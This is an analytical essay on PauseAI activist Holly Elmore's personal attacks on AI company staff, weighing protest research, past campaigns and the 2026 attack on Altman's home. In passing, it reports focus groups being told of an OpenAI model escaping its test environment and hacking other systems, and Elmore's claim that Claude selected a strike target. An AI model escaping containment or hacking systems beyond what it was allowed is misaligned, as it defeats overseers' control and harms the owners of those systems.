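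Two of Elmore's other claims are weaker. She told Shapira that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. She was unsure of the amount and cited no source, so the figure is unreliable. She also said that Claude had selected a school in Iran as a target and that the US strike on it killed about 150 people. In the same answer she admitted that nobody may ever know exactly what happened, so the claim is a poor basis for blaming anyone at Anthropic.

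In March 2026 Elmore went further and wrote on X that every flattering profile of Askell was there to "protect Claude carrying out acts of war". She had already complained to Wright about such profiles on 18 February, so her theory would require Anthropic to have arranged them before then, expecting bad news. Elmore told Shapira only that she "would not put it past them".

### The comparison with Nuremberg

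Elmore draws her harshest comparison with the Nuremberg trials of leading Nazis. She thinks the justification "I had to, because otherwise someone worse would" resembles the defendants' excuse that they were following orders. She also points out that crimes against humanity became a legal category only after the Nazis had committed them. People at AI companies may likewise assume that they are safe because they aren't breaking any law. She wants them to imagine a future in which the world narrowly avoids disaster and then puts them on trial.

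Elmore calls this "Holly's basilisk", after Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who didn't help create it. In her version, an employee who quits loses a chance at enormous wealth, but one who stays may die with everyone else or live to be remembered as one of history's great villains.

The Nazi comparison has an obvious problem, since the Nazis set out to murder people and the Amodeis say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Elmore made a less dramatic and better comparison when she told Shapira that people can already go to jail for breaking health codes, which puts far fewer lives at risk. On this view, the charge would be criminal recklessness, which doesn't require intent to harm.

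Shapira pressed Elmore on whether she would imprison people under a retroactive law. She said jail would be just for those who had knowingly put everyone at risk, although prosecutors might waive it in return for help making AI safe. She wanted an international court, not vigilante justice, and said she wasn't advocating executions. Later she added that she cares about punishment only so far as it prevents the problem. These answers don't fit together perfectly, since punishing people for what they have already done may be just but prevent nothing. She probably means that the prospect of a trial could persuade people to quit now. Shapira thought it would be simpler to outlaw building superintelligence and punish anyone who broke that law.

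Elmore knows that accusations can be dangerous. After the attack on Altman's home, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. Elmore replied that if this accusation inspired someone to hurt her, her blood would be on Weiss-Blatt's hands. Elmore rejects violence, but her comparison of Anthropic's staff to defendants at Nuremberg raises the same worry.

### Shapira's objection

Shapira is sympathetic to Elmore and thinks some of her criticisms are good ones that nobody else dares to make. But he objects when she claims to know what people are thinking. When Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined OpenAI, she said he had really wanted to work at Anthropic and couldn't get in. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. He thinks such guesses are unfair even if they are probably right, and that they distract from her stronger point that joining an AI company may be wrong whatever the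 motive.

Elmore accepted that she speculates about people's motives more than debaters normally allow. She argued that motives drive what people do, and that someone who hears an accurate guess about their own motives will recognise it even if the audience can't check. She also argued that waiting for proof favours the companies, because people rarely confess to bad motives and the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone is sure.

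Elmore is right that a ban on discussing motives would go too far. Carlsmith's shares, for example, are a legitimate subject, and he discussed them himself. But she relies on weak evidence for her own guesses. She took Ball's angry reaction as evidence that he was insecure, and suggested that Mowshowitz was hurt by her criticism because there was some truth in it. People also get upset when an accusation is false. In 2024 Elmore wrote that a critic's draft about one of her protests had hurt her because it read as an accusation of lying, and she clearly didn't think this proved the critic right.

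Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment and, like Elmore, wants an international treaty, dislikes her call-outs of company employees too. By her account, he told her he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement. She answered that she was only making people feel shame, from a distance, for something they were actually doing. She conceded to Shapira that she often writes more angrily than she needs to, and that she hasn't calculated all of her posts for their effect.

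### OpenAI, and whom she speaks for

Elmore also criticizes OpenAI. She called Ball a "traitor" before he went there, over remarks she took as support for AI companies seizing power from the government, and in September 2026 she released a podcast episode with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus titled "Pause OpenAI NOW!" But she spends much less time on Altman's character than on Dario Amodei's. She told Shapira that OpenAI at least signals that it will defer to the government, and that its employees don't expect Altman to be a moral hero the way Anthropic's expect Amodei to be.

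Elmore is hardest on Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety. This makes sense if Anthropic's reputation persuades conscientious people to work on frontier AI when they otherwise wouldn't. But an executive who sees her criticism may conclude that admitting the danger brings more abuse than keeping quiet.

Elmore mostly makes these criticisms on her personal accounts and presents them as her own opinions, while PauseAI US now concentrates on Congress. She told Shapira that she was "operating by my own integrity". But interviewers introduce her as the organisation's director, and PauseAI Global didn't separate her opinions from the organisation either when it disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US.

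## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

No experiment can settle PauseAI Global's moral objection to personal attacks, but both sides also make predictions. PauseAI Global expects hostility to lose the movement the trust it needs, and Elmore expects shame to push people out of AI companies. Some evidence is relevant to these predictions, though researchers gathered most of it for other purposes.

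### Experiments on extreme protest

In online arguments about PauseAI, sceptics of protest have cited *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six experiments on "extreme" protest actions, meaning ones that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and measured their reactions to stories about protests. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, puts the total at 3,399 participants.

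In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. They tended to find the extreme actions immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the activists and made them identify less with the movement. This was largely true whatever their politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, an account of the research, reports that even conservatives became less sympathetic to anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic.

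Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Donald Trump made people more willing to support Trump. Shaming Altman or Amodei would be self-defeating if it helped them in the same way. But the anti-Trump protesters that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event, so readers may simply have felt sorry for the people in the cars.

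The experiments are a reason to worry about call-outs, but they don't measure the effect of call-outs. Dolan and Stanford's account both list inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme behaviours, but neither gives a separate result for words alone. Because a post on X doesn't block anyone's way, calling Carlsmith a sellout may strike most people as rude but not immoral. It may also seem crueller than a traffic jam because it is aimed at one person.

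Willer also allows for an exception, saying that protesters might keep their moral standing if the public sees them as striking back against "a very immoral agent", such as a repressive dictatorship. Elmore is trying to persuade people that building frontier AI is roughly that immoral. Her call-outs will probably be received best by people who already agree with her and worst by those she still has to convince.

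Campaigners may also be poor judges of what works. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed that such tactics would win public support. Elmore's impression that her call-outs are working is therefore weak evidence, as is PauseAI Global's confidence in respectful dialogue.

### Why the wider research is mixed

James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, thinks the six experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* leave out an important difference in coverage. He points out that everyone in an experiment reads about a protest, whether it is moderate or extreme, while in real life the extreme one usually gets far more coverage. It could put off some of the people who hear about it and still do more for the cause than a polite protest that nobody notices.

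Researchers who used real news coverage got more encouraging results, though these are preliminary. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a project that collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years. The team picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of British adults.

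It also matters whether people turn against the activists or against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in the UK. The researchers found that disruptive protests could alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider climate movement.

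A harsh group may help a gentler one. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate faction more when the same movement also had a radical one. Elmore's posts could likewise help PauseAI Global by making its letters and marches look reasonable in comparison.

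But that only works if people can tell the two apart, which is hard when both are called PauseAI. The opposite happened with the LessWrong reader who hesitated to join PauseAI UK because of Elmore's manner. Fournes may have made the contrast easier to see by disendorsing the leadership of Elmore's organisation.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

A researcher who had taken part in several AI protests looked for lessons in Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, spending 70 to 80 hours on its history and surveying six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and from 1999 Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

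The campaigners cast the seed company Monsanto as a villain, calling it "Monsatan". The researcher concluded that AI protesters should talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, and where possible should blame someone in particular instead of "the AI arms race". One suggestion was to emphasise the hypocrisy of chief executives who acknowledge the risk of extinction and carry on anyway. This is very close to Elmore's argument.

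The history supports her less than the recommendation does. Monsanto is a company, and PauseAI Global is also willing to accuse companies, as it did in its mock trial outside Google DeepMind. The outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, among other things, also helped turn Europeans against GM crops. The campaigners had sympathetic politicians in several national governments. They also had no friends inside Monsanto to lose, whereas PauseAI has friends inside AI companies, and the researcher was unsure how much weight to give them.

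The scientific consensus is that GM crops are safe, so the campaign against them is also evidence that blaming a company can change policy even when the accusers are wrong about the danger.

### Tests of messages about AI

Campaigners have begun to test messages about AI directly, but have mostly compared different harms. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

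Social Change Lab got a similar result in March 2026 from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the EA Forum. The lab scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as opinion.

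Both PauseAI organisations build their case on the threat of extinction, so these results are bad news for both. Elmore could argue that the message fails because it doesn't name anyone to blame. That may be true, but neither study tested it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes a little closer, because its researchers tested an argument that cited named chief executives. In July 2026 they told focus groups to take catastrophic risks seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced this argument with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. This was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

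These were focus groups, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that PauseAI Global relies too heavily on quoting chief executives, at least when trying to reach conservatives. It does not show whether blaming the same men would work better.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about identifiable victims of AI raised concern more than stories built on statistics. But people may respond quite differently to stories about identifiable culprits.

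In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on mobilising people around AI governance. Its planned experiments varied the harm but not who was blamed for it. Testing the effect of blame would be fairly easy. Researchers could give three groups accounts of Google's late safety report that differ only in whether they blame Google, Hassabis or nobody, then compare how many people in each group sign a petition and what they think of the campaigners.

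### The quarrel over "traitor"

Elmore directs many of her call-outs at people in or near the AI safety community, some of whom might otherwise become allies. Their reactions are easier to find than the public's, though forum commenters are hardly a representative sample.

Besides calling Dean Ball a traitor, she used the word on the EA Forum about a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. She also made a further accusation there, which the founder denied. The founder complained that other users were treating this accusation as credible without evidence. In the founder's view, a community that excuses personal attacks, or reinterprets them kindly, discourages honest discussion.

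Another user defended Elmore, saying she had put into words what many people felt. The user thought founding Mechanize was a betrayal "of sorts", because people who use a community's trust for their own ends make everyone less trusting. In the user's view, the community had already been too quick to believe OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor convicted of fraud. But the user wouldn't have said "traitor", because the word turns something a person did into a permanent fact about who they are.

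Even Elmore's defender had to soften the charge to defend it. The two then argued about whether the founder's denial was firm enough, and in particular what "meaningfully" meant in it. Little of this concerned whether Mechanize should exist, which was presumably what Elmore cared about. Another commenter noted that Elmore had once argued on the same forum that criticism "needs to pay rent", and thought she had fallen short of her own standard.

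Some insiders have been more receptive to Elmore's broader criticism. When she wrote in 2025 that effective altruism lacked courage, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, strongly agreed and said he had struggled with the same problem there. Another reader, Chris Leong, also agreed but thought that shouting at people usually causes strife for little gain unless they can see a realistic alternative. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI and was responding to criticism of a whole community, so his reaction doesn't show that insulting a particular employee would make that employee leave.

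### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

Protesters who accuse someone also have to get the facts right, and Elmore's protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024 shows how easily they can get them wrong. She had planned a general protest about six weeks ahead. Then news broke that OpenAI had revised its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its products, and was working with the Pentagon. She made reversing this the protest's immediate demand.

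While drafting the press release, Elmore quoted OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of its guiding principles, and began calling the usage policy a "charter" too. The mistake made OpenAI look much worse, since breaking a founding promise is more serious than changing rules for customers. Proofreaders missed it, and Elmore repeated it aloud until she half believed it.

By her own account, she was horrified when she noticed the error. She corrected it conscientiously, spending hours finding copies, fixing those she could and noting what the earlier version had said. She also told the protesters' group chat, but she couldn't reach people who had only seen a flyer.

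Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake and that Elmore had corrected it, but he thought a bigger problem remained. The final wording said that OpenAI had changed its documents to work with the Pentagon. According to Samin, the company was only helping the Pentagon's research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI still banned customers from using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The press release mentioned none of this, and Samin said many of the protesters didn't know it.

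He also argued that the policy change mattered less than it seemed, because OpenAI could have made a separate agreement with the military without changing its public rules. He wanted the effective altruism community to find a way to prevent misleading campaigns like this one.

Elmore replied that his draft had opened with the charter error and had accused her of not changing the protest enough after correcting it. She found the rest of his criticism unclear and disagreed with the parts she understood. She particularly objected to words like "deceptive", which she thought would give readers a false impression of her. She also said that PauseAI US wasn't an effective altruism organisation and wouldn't submit to the community's supervision. Another forum user took her side, arguing that many people would be concerned about OpenAI going back on a policy against military work, whichever document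 it was in.

That user had a point, since a company that loosens its rules on military work deserves scrutiny even if its first projects are harmless. But Samin was right about the omission. Most people who hear that an AI company is working with the Pentagon will think of weapons, and one more sentence in the press release would have corrected that impression. Elmore replied to Samin in the thread but never explained why she left it out.

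Elmore's mistake would probably have been worse if she had accused Altman personally, mainly because it would have been harder to correct. Anyone could compare OpenAI's charter with its usage policy and see that she had mixed them up. If she had written that Altman changed the policy because he wanted to profit from war, there would have been no document to check, and his denial would have convinced nobody who already distrusted him. The founder of Mechanize had much the same problem.

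An individual also has more to lose than a company. The charter error seems to have done OpenAI very little harm. Samin's suggestion that Elmore had misled people left her in tears on the night of the protest, though he later said he hadn't meant to upset her. She has since made far harsher accusations against other people, often about motives she can't check.

Campaigners can sometimes be right to accuse an individual, because one person may have made the decision and naming only the company can hide that. But they need better evidence than they would for a complaint about a company's policy, and the accused person should be able to answer it.

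### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. These were still allegations when Goldman reported on the case on 15 April.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI Global's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages there and that none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore told Shapira that the server's moderators had warned Moreno-Gama and that he never completed the steps to become a member. Her own organisation runs a separate server.

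He had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, the group whose founders Elmore had expelled. Stop AI said he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Moderators can ban such talk from a forum but have little control over what happens after someone leaves.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the movement's rhetoric. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Her examples were Yudkowsky's warnings and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore held a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than humans, though she acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder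 of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagreed with her about who is responsible. He said it was easy to confuse people who want to regulate or pause a technology with those who want to destroy it by force, and wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He also thought that ignoring people's concerns could make things worse, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence when nobody listened to them. If he is right, lawful protest may reduce the risk of violence by giving frightened people another way to act.

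Two alarming cases can't show which effect is larger. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. But a single attacker can kill someone, so the small proportion isn't very reassuring.

Weiss-Blatt's accusation is mainly about warnings of extinction. PauseAI Global and Elmore both give these warnings, and Altman has given them too, so PauseAI Global can't answer Weiss-Blatt by pointing out that it avoids personal attacks. It would be unreasonable to expect campaigners to keep quiet about a danger they have good grounds to believe in, but they can be honest about how uncertain it is and explain what people can lawfully do about it.

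A warning may convince someone that there is an emergency, and blaming a named person adds a different risk by giving them somebody to be angry with. Nothing in the public account of the April attack connects the suspect with Elmore's call-outs, and Altman was famous enough to be a target without them. The risk is easier to see for people like Carlsmith and Askell, who are much less famous than Altman and probably have less protection.

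Elmore replied to Weiss-Blatt that a public accusation could get her hurt, which supports this worry. She told Shapira that some of the comments she received afterwards were frightening.
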